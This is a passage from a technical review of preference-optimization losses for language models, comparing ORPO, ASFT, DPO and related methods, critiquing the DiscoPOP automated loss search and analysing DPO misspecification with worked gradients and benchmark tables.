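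### The algebra of ORPO and ASFT

ORPO and ASFT began as one-stage methods that train a base model on the SFT loss plus λ times an alignment term, without a reference model or a β. (The ASFT paper writes β for λ.) *ORPO* (2024) argues that a probability ratio combined with SFT would suppress rejected responses too strongly. The odds ratio reaches a given margin with a smaller gap between the two probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 differ by 0.18 in log-probability but by 0.41 in log-odds.

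Since σ(o) = p, ASFT's alignment term at β = 1 is

−log p_w − log(1 − p_l),

and ORPO's expands to

−log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log( p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w) ).

If two independent events have probabilities p_w and p_l, the expression inside the last logarithm is the probability that exactly one of them occurs. It cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive and ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues assume that p_w + p_l is at most 1, which per-token averages can violate, but the bound doesn't require this.

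Both expansions contain −log p_w, the SFT loss per token, so Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that the separate SFT term may be redundant. This is true of ASFT, whose full loss is −(1 + λ) log p_w − λ log(1 − p_l), so the SFT term changes only a weight. But in ORPO, the last logarithm can cancel most of the likelihood term. If p_w and p_l fall from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.06 and 0.04, ASFT's alignment term rises from 1.20 to 2.85, while ORPO's stays at about 0.5. ORPO's alignment term therefore does little to keep the chosen response likely. For the same reason, minimizing the upper bound need not minimize ORPO's loss when a network cannot fit every pair, although Gorbatovski and colleagues say it does so automatically.

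### Moving fine-tuning into its own stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the inference by training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in three ways. The separate SFT stage used the chosen responses from the same dataset, so it added no new data.

| | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO, Arena-Hard | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the base model | 14.8% | 8.4% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
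| SFT, then the full one-stage loss | 13.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then the alignment term alone | 24.1% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 10.6% |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected. SFT alone scored 6.7% and 3.5% on the two benchmarks, and SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4% and 17.5%.

The conversion brought ORPO level with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The middle row shows that adding an SFT stage was not enough. Both methods improved only when preference training left out the SFT term. The last two rows make a cleaner comparison than the first and last because they share a starting model, a dataset and a range of learning rates, while the learning rates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than ten. Zhao and colleagues also found in their earlier RainbowPO ablation that an SFT term lowered the score.

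The SFT stage can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned seven starting models on 1% to 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 dialogues, and applied all eight methods to each. With 5 to 10% of the dialogues, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. No method that started from the base model matched the results with full SFT.

### What β does to an odds-ratio loss

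Adding β changes ASFT more than ORPO. The gradient weights of ASFT on the two log-probabilities per token are

d_w = β · σ(−βo_w)/(1 − p_w) and d_l = β · σ(βo_l)/(1 − p_l).

At β = 1 these reduce to 1 and p_l/(1 − p_l). Training then approaches SFT as the rejected response becomes unlikely, because its weight goes to zero while the chosen response's weight stays constant. A smaller β brings the two weights closer together. When both responses have p = 0.1, the rejected one gets 11% of the chosen one's weight at β = 1 and 80% at β = 0.1.

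In *ASFT*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had presented the original weighting as an advantage. They argued that Bradley-Terry losses lower the rejected response's probability faster than they raise the chosen one's. Their argument compares derivatives with respect to probabilities, but with respect to log-probabilities, DPO weights the two responses equally. They also reported that ASFT beat DPO and its variants on Arena-Hard.

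The results differed under the shared protocol, where tuning β improved ASFT more than ORPO. Compared with fixing β at 1 and using the best learning rate for that setting, tuning β raised the 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 points for ASFT. On summarization with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. Subtracting these gains from the final scores puts ASFT without β tuning at about 12.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 43.8% on summarization, not far above the SFT models' 10.3% and 35.6%.

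### The main comparison

For the full comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues used three setups. In one, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on 73,396 pairs to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with 500 from a curated validation set. In the other two, they trained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B as general assistants, with SFT on UltraChat followed by one pass over 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of β for each method and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The paper's experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

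| Method | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.6% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 2.6% |
| DPO | 91.2% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 28.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 10.7% | 6.6% | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% |
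| NCA | 91.8% | 10.3% | 5.1% | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 10.6% | 4.8% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | 87.2% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 20.8% | 13.5% |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods scored within 2.4 points of one another, and a pointwise method led. At 8B parameters, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on both benchmarks. ORPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, although it came last in the margin-dynamics study. Its raw win rate was 28.6%, compared with 23.7% for DPO, but correcting for length removed most of that lead.

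A permutation test compared the two groups by counting how many ways of dividing the eight scores into two groups of four give a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction.

| Pairwise average minus pointwise average | 3B | p | 8B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
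| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench, 10-point scale | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest p-value the test can return is 1/70, or 0.014. It returns this value whenever all four pairwise methods outscore all four pointwise ones, whether by 5 points or by a tenth of a point. A standard correction for testing four metrics would require a p-value below 0.0125, which no result could reach. The four metrics also describe the same trained models, and two of them come from AlpacaEval 2, so the repeated 0.014 at 8B is not four independent confirmations.

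The size of the gap is better evidence. At 8B, the worst pairwise method leads the best pointwise one by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each score. The lead also held when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings, so it does not depend on one lucky setting per method. The pairwise averages ranged from 25.7% to 27.1% and the pointwise ones from 20.3% to 22.8%.

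Tuning could have biased the comparison in either direction. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose settings by their benchmark scores, which favours methods tried with more settings. At 8B, the listed grids contain 112 settings for the pointwise methods and 67 for the pairwise ones, so this should have helped the pointwise methods, which lost. But the pointwise methods NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

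At 8B, the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses remained even though the best β for every log-ratio method was small, between 0.0003 and 0.003. In the February 2025 version of the paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues had inferred that the methods should perform similarly at small β. They based this on a proof that as β approaches zero, ASFT's gradient points in the same direction as ORPO's, and the other methods' gradients point in the same direction as DPO's. (For SimPO, this requires DPO to use length-normalized probabilities too.) But the proof assumes a fixed policy as β shrinks. In training, a smaller β also allows larger log-ratios, so the product of β and the log-ratio need not become small.

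### Mathematics and matched scores

A program can check the answers to mathematical problems, so no model judge is needed. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks and four random seeds.

They also addressed a weakness in the main comparison, where most of the eight losses differ in several ways at once. ORPO and ASFT share a score and a logistic function, as do DPO and NCA, but NCA also has a term that lowers the chosen response's score. The appendix adds two more matched pairs. Each pair puts a single score into both a pairwise logistic loss and a pointwise loss like ASFT's. One pair uses the score from AlphaPO, which replaces SimPO's log p with (1 − p^(−α))/α. The other uses f-DPO's forward KL score, −β · π_ref/π_θ.

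| Average accuracy | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| AlphaPO score, pairwise | 29.5% | 31.6% |
| AlphaPO score, pointwise | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Forward KL score, pairwise | 26.7% | 28.4% |
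| Forward KL score, pointwise | 26.4% | 27.5% |

Among the original eight methods, the results of the pairwise and pointwise groups overlap at 7B. At 14B, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, and the pairwise average is 1.5 points higher. The matched pairs show the same tendency. Their gaps at 7B are 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between seeds, but at 14B the pairwise loss leads by 2.4 points for AlphaPO and 0.9 for forward KL. The choice of score still matters for forward KL, which trailed DPO by more than 3 points with either kind of loss.

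These additions favor pairwise losses. The forward KL score can never be positive, and neither can AlphaPO's at the α values that worked best. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score toward positive values, which these scores cannot reach. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so it does not have this problem. Adding a constant to the scores might therefore have improved the pointwise versions.

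Gorbatovski and colleagues also repeated the chat setup with Mistral 7B to test a third model family, and they base their conclusion on the Llama, Mistral and Qwen runs together. The lowest learning rate tried worked best for six of the eight methods on Mistral and seven of the eight on the larger Qwen model, so some methods might have done better at even lower rates.

### The prompt-bias explanation

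Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to the average score of a prompt's responses, which they call prompt bias. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so its derivatives with respect to the two scores sum to zero. For ASFT at β = 1, the sum is

σ(o_w) + σ(o_l) − 1,

which is zero only when o_w = −o_l. ASFT therefore tries to centre each pair on zero as well as separate it. The table gives the push on each score for three pairs with the same difference of 2.

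| Chosen score | Rejected score | ORPO, each response | ASFT, chosen up | ASFT, rejected down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

On this account, a network with limited capacity uses part of it to shift the averages and has less left for ranking. The proof establishes only that pointwise losses reward such shifts, not that the shifts use up capacity in a language model.

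The account also fits some of the methods better than others. NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero score responses by log-ratios, which are zero at the start of training because the policy equals the reference model. These methods have no initial bias to remove and can only limit bias that develops later. ASFT's log-odds differ between prompts from the start, which may be why it trailed the other three at 8B.

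Gorbatovski and colleagues isolated the mechanism in a toy experiment. Each prompt was a random number x between 0 and 1, and each of its two responses was a single quality score. They centred the two scores on zero and then, in the biased condition, added 0.9 to both whenever x was below 0.5. The response with the higher score was almost always the winner. A network with one hidden layer of 1 to 8 units received x and a response's score and learned to rank the pairs. The researchers ran each configuration 1,000 times.

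To measure prompt bias, they used an intraclass correlation:

2 · (variance of the average score per prompt)/(variance of all scores) − 1.

It is −1 when every prompt has the same average score and 1 when the two responses to each prompt always have equal scores.

Without the added 0.9, all losses ranked equally well at every network size. With it, pointwise training reduced the correlation more than pairwise training did. Pairwise and pointwise losses had similar accuracy with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were clearly more accurate with three, and accuracy was similar again with more than four.

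The experiment's design makes a gap between pairwise and pointwise losses likely. The quality score given to the network already ranks every pair correctly, so a pairwise loss only requires the network to pass that score through. A pointwise loss also rewards subtracting a step at x = 0.5, which takes extra hidden units. The experiment shows that prompt bias can cause such a gap, but not that it caused the one in the Llama models.

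Gorbatovski and colleagues liken one hidden unit to the 3B chat setup, three to the 8B setup and more than four to summarization. They made this match after seeing the results, without independently measuring how hard each task was for each model. The mathematics scores also agree with the idea that losses differ most at intermediate difficulty. At 14B, the pairwise average was 0.3 points higher than the pointwise average on GSM8K, where most methods solved about 87% of problems, and 3.8 points higher on the harder MATH500. On the 2024 AIME, where every method solved about 2%, the averages differed by 0.1 points. However, very easy and very hard tests hide differences between methods, whatever their cause.

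Measurements on the trained Llama models partly support the theory. At 8B, the correlation was higher for pairwise methods, as predicted, but results were mixed for the 3B chat models and for summarization. The summarization result is hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that a model with spare capacity will remove the bias under pointwise training and keep more of it under pairwise training.

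### Beyond fixed binary pairs

Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusion to fixed datasets of binary preferences. They did not test online sampling, rankings of more than two responses, or models with more than 14 billion parameters. Outside mathematics, all the scores came from model judges, which have their own biases.

Other comparisons suggest that the kind of data matters too. KTO, a pointwise method, did worse than DPO on chatbot prompts in the reward-aware preference optimization ablations, but better in Haldar and colleagues' safety experiments. Neither study was designed to isolate the effect of using a pairwise or pointwise loss. Still, a pointwise loss may suit safety data because it controls each response's score separately, and a harmful answer should become unlikely whatever the alternative is.

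## Automated search for new preference losses

People designed all the losses discussed so far. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 design losses instead. The loss they chose from the results, discovered preference optimization (DiscoPOP), fits GPO's template ℓ(βρ) but violates its condition that ℓ′(0) be negative.

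### The search loop

Each round of the search had four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote a short rationale, a name and a Python function. The function took the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and the reference model, and returned a loss for each pair.
2. Unit tests checked the code, for instance for the shape of its output. After a failure, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
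3. The new loss replaced DPO in a standard recipe for a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters that had already gone through SFT. Every candidate used β = 0.05 and the same learning rate.
4. The trained model answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, and GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10. The average score went back into the prompt for the next round.

The first prompt contained the code and scores of four known losses: DPO (7.888), SLiC's hinge (7.881), IPO (7.840) and a pairwise version of KTO (7.603). Each training run took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs, so the roughly 100 candidates needed about 400 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation. Seeing the scores helped GPT-4. In a smaller trial with image classifier losses, it found worse losses and refined them less when it could not see the results.

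In the published log of one run, GPT-4 worked through ideas from the classification literature, such as margins, blends with the hinge loss and label smoothing. Some of its reasoning was wrong. It wrote that a logistic loss with a margin had outperformed the hinge loss, although the logistic loss scored 7.71 and the hinge loss 7.88. It also proposed giving "older" samples less weight, but it set the weights by position in the batch, which has nothing to do with age. Its next proposal, the performance adaptive decay logistic loss (PADLL), came from this mistaken idea and became one of the strongest.

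### Scores in the search and on held-out tasks

Lu and colleagues catalogued seven discovered losses and tested them on tasks not used in the search. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4. The last column gives raw win rates against human-preferred summaries of 694 Reddit posts.

| Loss | Form | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic | 7.888 | 12.81% | 88.3% |
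| DPO, model published by Hugging Face | logistic | 7.810 | 14.73% | – |
| SLiC | hinge | 7.881 | 13.16% | 83.0% |
| DBAQL | logistic and exponential, weighted by the variance of the margins | 7.978 | 11.41% | 84.7% |
| AQL | logistic at low margins, hinge at high ones | 7.953 | 13.63% | 81.9% |
| PADLL | logistic, halved at negative margins | 7.941 | 14.89% | 88.5% |
| AQFL | logistic and hinge, weighted by distance from a moving threshold | 7.931 | 15.55% | 85.0% |
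| CELL | half logistic, half exponential | 7.925 | 12.26% | 86.3% |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | logistic at negative margins, exponential at positive ones | 7.916 | 14.78% | 87.6% |
| PFL | halved logistic if the policy ranks the pair correctly, doubled hinge if not | 7.900 | 10.67% | 79.8% |

The dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss (DBAQL) ranked first in the search but scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Its length-corrected win rate against the SFT model was 54.4%, compared with 63.3% for DPO. Across the seven discovered losses, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 scores is only 0.14.

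The search trained one model per candidate, and MT-Bench scores are noisy. The logistic loss with a margin gives an estimate of that noise because it is nearly identical to DPO. Its margin of 0.1 shifts βρ by 0.005, which changes any pair's gradient weight by at most half a percent. Yet it scored 0.18 below DPO, twice DBAQL's lead over DPO. The DPO model published by Hugging Face, which the recipe was meant to reproduce, scored 0.08 below the search's own DPO model. With noise of this size, the best of 20 losses exactly as good as DPO would typically beat their average by more than 0.1.

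DBAQL is close to DPO. Its code computes the quantile that the loss is named after but never uses it. When the margins in a batch have a variance of 4 or more, the logistic part gets at least 98% of the weight, so DBAQL is nearly the same as the DPO loss with β raised by 11%.

A coding error can also cause the search to discard a reasonable idea. When GPT-4 tried label smoothing, its code averaged two opposing terms and put 55% of the weight on the rejected response. The loss therefore had its minimum at a negative margin, and the trained model scored only 6.43. The unit tests did not catch the error, and GPT-4 concluded that label smoothing might not suit preference training and went on to other ideas.

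Lu and colleagues chose the log ratio modulated loss (LRML) for its performance on held-out tasks and its unusual shape, and named it DiscoPOP, although it ranked sixth of the seven losses in the search. Because they used the held-out tasks to help select it, those tasks are no longer a clean test of it. PADLL did about as well on them but lacks the unusual shape.

DiscoPOP's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.2%, compared with 11.2% for DPO, with standard errors of about 1 point. Its length-corrected lead was also 2 points, but the published DPO model nearly matched DiscoPOP. On summaries, DiscoPOP scored slightly below DPO. In the third task, which trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, DiscoPOP earned slightly higher rewards than DPO at β between 0.025 and 0.1.

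### The slope at the starting point

With z = βρ, the DiscoPOP loss is

ℓ(z) = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−z)) + s · e^(−z), where s = σ(z/τ) and τ = 0.05.

The small τ makes the switch from logistic to exponential abrupt. The weight s rises from 5% to 95% as z goes from −0.15 to 0.15.

(The paper's first formula for the loss has s − 1 in place of 1 − s. With that sign, the loss would fall without limit as the margin became more negative, and training would favour the rejected response. The next line of the paper and GPT-4's code have the correct sign.)

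Differentiating gives

ℓ′(z) = (s(1 − s)/τ) · (e^(−z) − log(1 + e^(−z))) − (1 − s) · σ(−z) − s · e^(−z).

At z = 0, s is ½, so

ℓ′(0) = 5 · (1 − 0.693) − 0.25 − 0.5 = +0.784.

The last two terms are the slopes of the logistic and exponential losses. Together they contribute −0.75, which pushes the margin up, as intended. The first term comes from the changing weight. At zero, the exponential loss is 1 and the logistic loss is only 0.693, so raising z shifts weight to the larger loss and increases the total. If the code had treated the weight as a constant when differentiating, as AMaPO does with its margin, the slope would have been −0.75. CELL has this slope because it fixes both weights at one half.

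| z | ρ at β = 0.05 | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 | 1.313 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| −0.119 | −2.37 | 0.786 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.847 | +0.78 | −0.50 |
| 0.072 | 1.44 | 0.878 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 0.24 | 4.8 | 0.785 | −0.75 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.368 | −0.37 | −0.27 |

At the start of training every pair has z = 0, so the gradient of the first batch is −1.57 times DPO's. The first update therefore lowers the chosen response's log-probability and raises the rejected one's. A pair trained only on its own gradient would settle in the local minimum at z = −0.119, where the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are 9% of their value under the reference model. Lu and colleagues noticed the reversal and suggest that it might act as a curriculum or add useful randomness.

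GPO's condition is sufficient but not necessary for the best score to have the right sign. If 73% of raters prefer the first response of an isolated pair, the score that minimises the expected loss is z = 1.25 for DiscoPOP and 1.0 for DPO. For an 88% majority, the scores are 2.1 and 2.0. DiscoPOP's global optimum therefore favours the majority's choice and lies close to DPO's, but descent from the reference model first moves away from that optimum.

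### Stuck runs, collapsed runs and successful ones

GPT-4's loss used σ(ρ) as the weight, without β, so changing β would have changed the shape of the loss as well as its scale. Lu and colleagues therefore replaced the weight with σ(βρ/τ) after the search. The two versions are identical at β = 0.05. In GPT-4's version, the slope at zero becomes negative, as it should be, once β exceeds about 0.10. In the corrected version, the slope at zero is positive at every β, and a pair must cross a local maximum in the loss at a margin of 0.072/β.

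At β = 0.01, the loss has a local maximum at a margin of 7.2, so the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one must increase about 1,300-fold before minimizing the loss pushes the margin up. In the film-review task, the run at this β got stuck producing mostly negative reviews. Lu and colleagues suspect that the local minimum caused this, and the calculation supports that explanation.

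Runs with β of 2.5 or 5 failed differently, with the loss spiking before the model's outputs became invalid numbers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the non-convex region produced a large gradient. A numerical overflow seems more likely, because the slope of the loss in z never exceeds 1 in size, which is also DPO's limit. In single precision, e^(−z) becomes infinite when z falls below about −88, while s rounds to zero, and multiplying the two gives an invalid number. This happens at a margin of about −35 when β = 2.5, compared with −1,770 when β = 0.05.

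At β = 0.05, the hill in the loss is low, and its top is only 1.44 from the start in ρ. A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a change of 0.005 per token across 300 tokens is enough to cross the hill, and ordinary variation between updates can carry some pairs over. Beyond the hill, the gradient on a pair rises to about 0.75, 1.7 times DPO's at the same margin, while pairs in the local minimum have zero gradient. The pairs that have crossed can then dominate updates to the shared parameters and carry other pairs over too.

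The measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it. After training on film reviews, 92.4% of the pairs were past the hilltop, 1.35% lay between the minimum and the hilltop, and 6.2% were below the minimum. In the chat experiment, Lu and colleagues plotted accuracy on held-out pairs for DPO, SLiC, PADLL and DiscoPOP, and DiscoPOP's was the lowest.

Lu and colleagues also propose that the local minimum is useful because it traps pairs with unreliable labels. The two reviews in the trapped pairs differed by 0.98 on average in sentiment score, compared with 3.86 across all pairs. However, the paper appears to have swapped the averages for pairs above and below the minimum, since only the reverse assignment reproduces the overall average. With the swap corrected, pairs below the minimum also had close scores, differing by 1.14 on average. Any preference loss, including DPO, would tend to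 leave close pairs with low margins, so these figures don't show that the local minimum separated them from the rest.

### Learned mirror maps

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, searched over curves instead of code. Their framework, mirror preference optimization (MPO), replaces RLHF's KL penalty with a Bregman divergence generated by a mirror map, a convex function whose gradient converts probabilities into unrestricted scores. Writing k for that conversion, the score of a pair is

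β · [ k(π_θ(y_w)) − k(π_ref(y_w)) − k(π_θ(y_l)) + k(π_ref(y_l)) ].

Setting k = log gives βρ. MPO transforms each probability separately, whereas f-DPO transforms the ratio π_θ/π_ref. A one-stage version of MPO drops the reference model and adds a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response. This version becomes ORPO when k is the log-odds.

Alfano and colleagues searched over three increasing functions. One was k, another was applied to the pair's score, and the third was applied to the chosen response's probability. They represented each function as a small neural network with non-negative weights. In every generation, they made 256 slightly altered copies of the objective, trained an agent with each, and moved the parameters towards the alterations that worked best.

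Training so many language models would have been too expensive, so the agents were simulated robots. An ant-like robot that could already walk on four legs had to learn to walk on three from 1,280 pairs of recorded movements. The search selected losses by the true reward in the simulator, which avoids the noise of a model judge. The table gives the average reward of 25 trained agents. For comparison, an agent trained directly on the new task earned 3,900.

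| Objective | Clean data | Mixed quality | 10% of labels flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| Best existing method | 3,683 (SimPO) | 3,117 (SimPO) | 3,162 (IPO) | 2,049 (SFT) |
| Evolved on mixed-quality data | 3,560 | 3,627 | 3,371 | 2,681 |
| Evolved with 30% flipped labels | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

The evolved objectives transferred well between versions of this dataset. Their gradients grew as the chosen movement became more likely than the rejected one, whereas DPO's gradients shrink. When Alfano and colleagues fixed the outer function to DPO's logistic one, the two-stage search rediscovered DPO.

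The objectives with a learned outer function performed poorly when transferred to language models. Alfano and colleagues suggest that an ever-growing push suits the robot task, where the data cover most situations, but causes over-optimization when the data are sparse. The evolved curves had also received only log-probabilities between −14 and −8 and were irregular outside that range. A response of several hundred tokens would usually have a far lower log-probability.

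Alfano and colleagues took a general lesson from the search, that a loss should keep widening the margin after the policy ranks a pair correctly. They designed a loss by hand that starts as SFT and gradually turns into a version of SimPO. It is only loosely related to the loss the search found, because SimPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while the evolved loss's gradient increased. In three combinations of model and dataset, the best of three schedules had the highest raw win rate on AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B as judge. After length correction, it led DPO by about 1 point in two combinations and trailed it by 2 points in the third. They also trained the new loss with a learning rate 100 times that of DPO's preference stage.

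*Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) applies the same approach to reinforcement learning for reasoning. It evolves neural mirror maps for the penalty in policy optimization and selects them by task performance, such as accuracy on GSM8K or the share of programming problems solved. To encourage transfer, it averages that performance over a group of related tasks during the search.

### Searches by language models in 2025 and 2026

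*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to DiscoPOP, uses a language model to write preference losses for a different kind of policy, one that solves combinatorial optimization problems such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The policy builds many tours for each map, and a program measures their lengths, so the preference labels are exact.

AutoPref searches for two programs. The first turns a pair of solutions into a loss, and the second sets each pair's weight within the sampled set. AutoPref searches for the loss program first, with all pairs weighted equally, then freezes it and searches for the weighting program. Each candidate is used for brief training runs from two starting points, a random policy and a partly trained one, and its score is the average improvement in solution cost over a hand-designed baseline. Using both starting points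 guards against selecting losses that only speed up early training.

Before any training, automatic checks reject unsuitable programs. One check requires the gradients to reverse when the two solutions are swapped. As described, it would not have caught DiscoPOP's flaw at the starting point, because the gradients of a loss that pushes every pair the wrong way also reverse when the labels are swapped. Testing whether ℓ′(0) is negative would have caught the flaw with very little computation.

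Gu and colleagues froze each discovered objective and trained new policies at the original problem size and two others. The complete objective beat the hand-designed preference losses in all twelve settings. For tours of 100 cities, the size used in the search, the gap to the optimal length fell from 0.17% with the baseline loss to 0.09%, and for 1,000 cities it fell from 10.6% to 9.4%. Some differences were tiny, such as 804.16 against 804.38 on the largest flow-shop scheduling problems. Each type of problem had its own search, so the results show transfer only across sizes within a type.

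The loss found for tours is logistic, but it shrinks the margin when two tours differ greatly in length. The weighting program gives such pairs more influence. BOPO, a hand-designed competitor, instead enlarges the margin for these pairs. On 100-city tours, the discovered loss alone reduced average tour length by 0.0039 relative to the baseline, and the discovered weights alone reduced it by 0.0011. Together they reduced it by 0.0067, more than the sum of their separate gains.

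Other searches look for reinforcement learning algorithms instead of preference losses. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reuses the DiscoPOP system with OpenAI's o3-mini, starts from a handcrafted algorithm and keeps the candidate that performs best on the training tasks. It notes that such searches usually test tens of algorithms, while symbolic evolution tests thousands. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) starts from GRPO and uses language-model agents to propose, implement, verify and evaluate changes to it, then reflect on the results. Its evidence comes mainly from mathematical reasoning benchmarks, and transfer to dialogue, programming and tool use remains untested.

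Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, measured the selection effect with a benchmark that covers 14 areas of machine learning, but not preference optimization. The benchmark hides the final test datasets from the agent until its search is over. None of the three open-weight models they tested consistently beat the standard algorithms, which the agents were free to reimplement. The standard algorithms' relative rating rose from 1129 on the search datasets to 1144 on the hidden ones, while that of the best agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, fell from 1031 to 998. These shifts are small, and Goldie and colleagues describe them only as signs of overfitting to the search datasets.

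Independent retests of DiscoPOP are hard to find. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* gives an idea of what a retest would need, since ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO on GSM8K did not meet the strict threshold for significance in that study. DiscoPOP's original lead on AlpacaEval 2 was 2 points, based on one training run per loss.

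## Why losses with the same optimum can train different policies

DiscoPOP's best score for a pair is close to DPO's, yet its first update moves the policy in the opposite direction. Most theorems that unify direct alignment losses compare global minimizers over all possible policies, given unlimited data, so they can't reveal such a difference. Rafailov and colleagues relied on the same idealization when they described DPO as implicitly optimizing RLHF's objective.

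### Projecting the reward onto a limited policy class

A real network can express only some policies, and therefore only some implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats a reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for each possible pair of prompt and response. The implicit rewards of a network with d weights form a surface of at most d dimensions in that space, and d is far smaller than the number of possible pairs.

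If the true reward lies on the surface, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO finds it given enough data. Otherwise, DPO picks the point on the surface that minimizes

Σ n(y,y′) · KL( p(y≻y′) ‖ p_θ(y≻y′) ),

where n(y,y′) is how often the dataset compares y with y′, p is the raters' preference probability, and p_θ is the one implied by the policy. When the policy can match every preference, all the terms reach zero together and the counts don't matter. When it cannot, the counts determine which preferences it gets wrong.

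The paper's smallest example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Lowering θ raises the average reward because it makes B more likely and A less likely. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C push θ down, but comparisons of A with C push it up, because A is better than C and the policy makes A more likely than C only when θ is positive.

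| Comparisons A–B, B–C, A–C | Method | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.10 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.969 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.199 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | IPO | −0.10 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 1.03 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

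With the unbalanced dataset, DPO makes the best response the least likely and ends with a lower reward than it started with. The DPO values match an exact calculation at β = 1 in which the raters' choices occur at their true frequencies, so noise is not the cause and more data in the same proportions would not help. If A–B and B–C comparisons are equally common, DPO moves the wrong way once A–C comparisons are more than 3.65 times as common as either.

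Losses that share DPO's optimum under BPO's theorem also give different values of θ here. On the unbalanced data, the exponential loss with half of DPO's β gives θ = 0.39, and the Savage loss gives 0.43. These differences are small, but there would be none with a fully flexible policy.

The example also shows that misspecification can make DPO fail even when coverage is good. Earlier work had argued that DPO needs good coverage, meaning a reference model that gives every good response a reasonable probability. Here the reference model gives each response a probability of one third.

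### The AuxDPO correction

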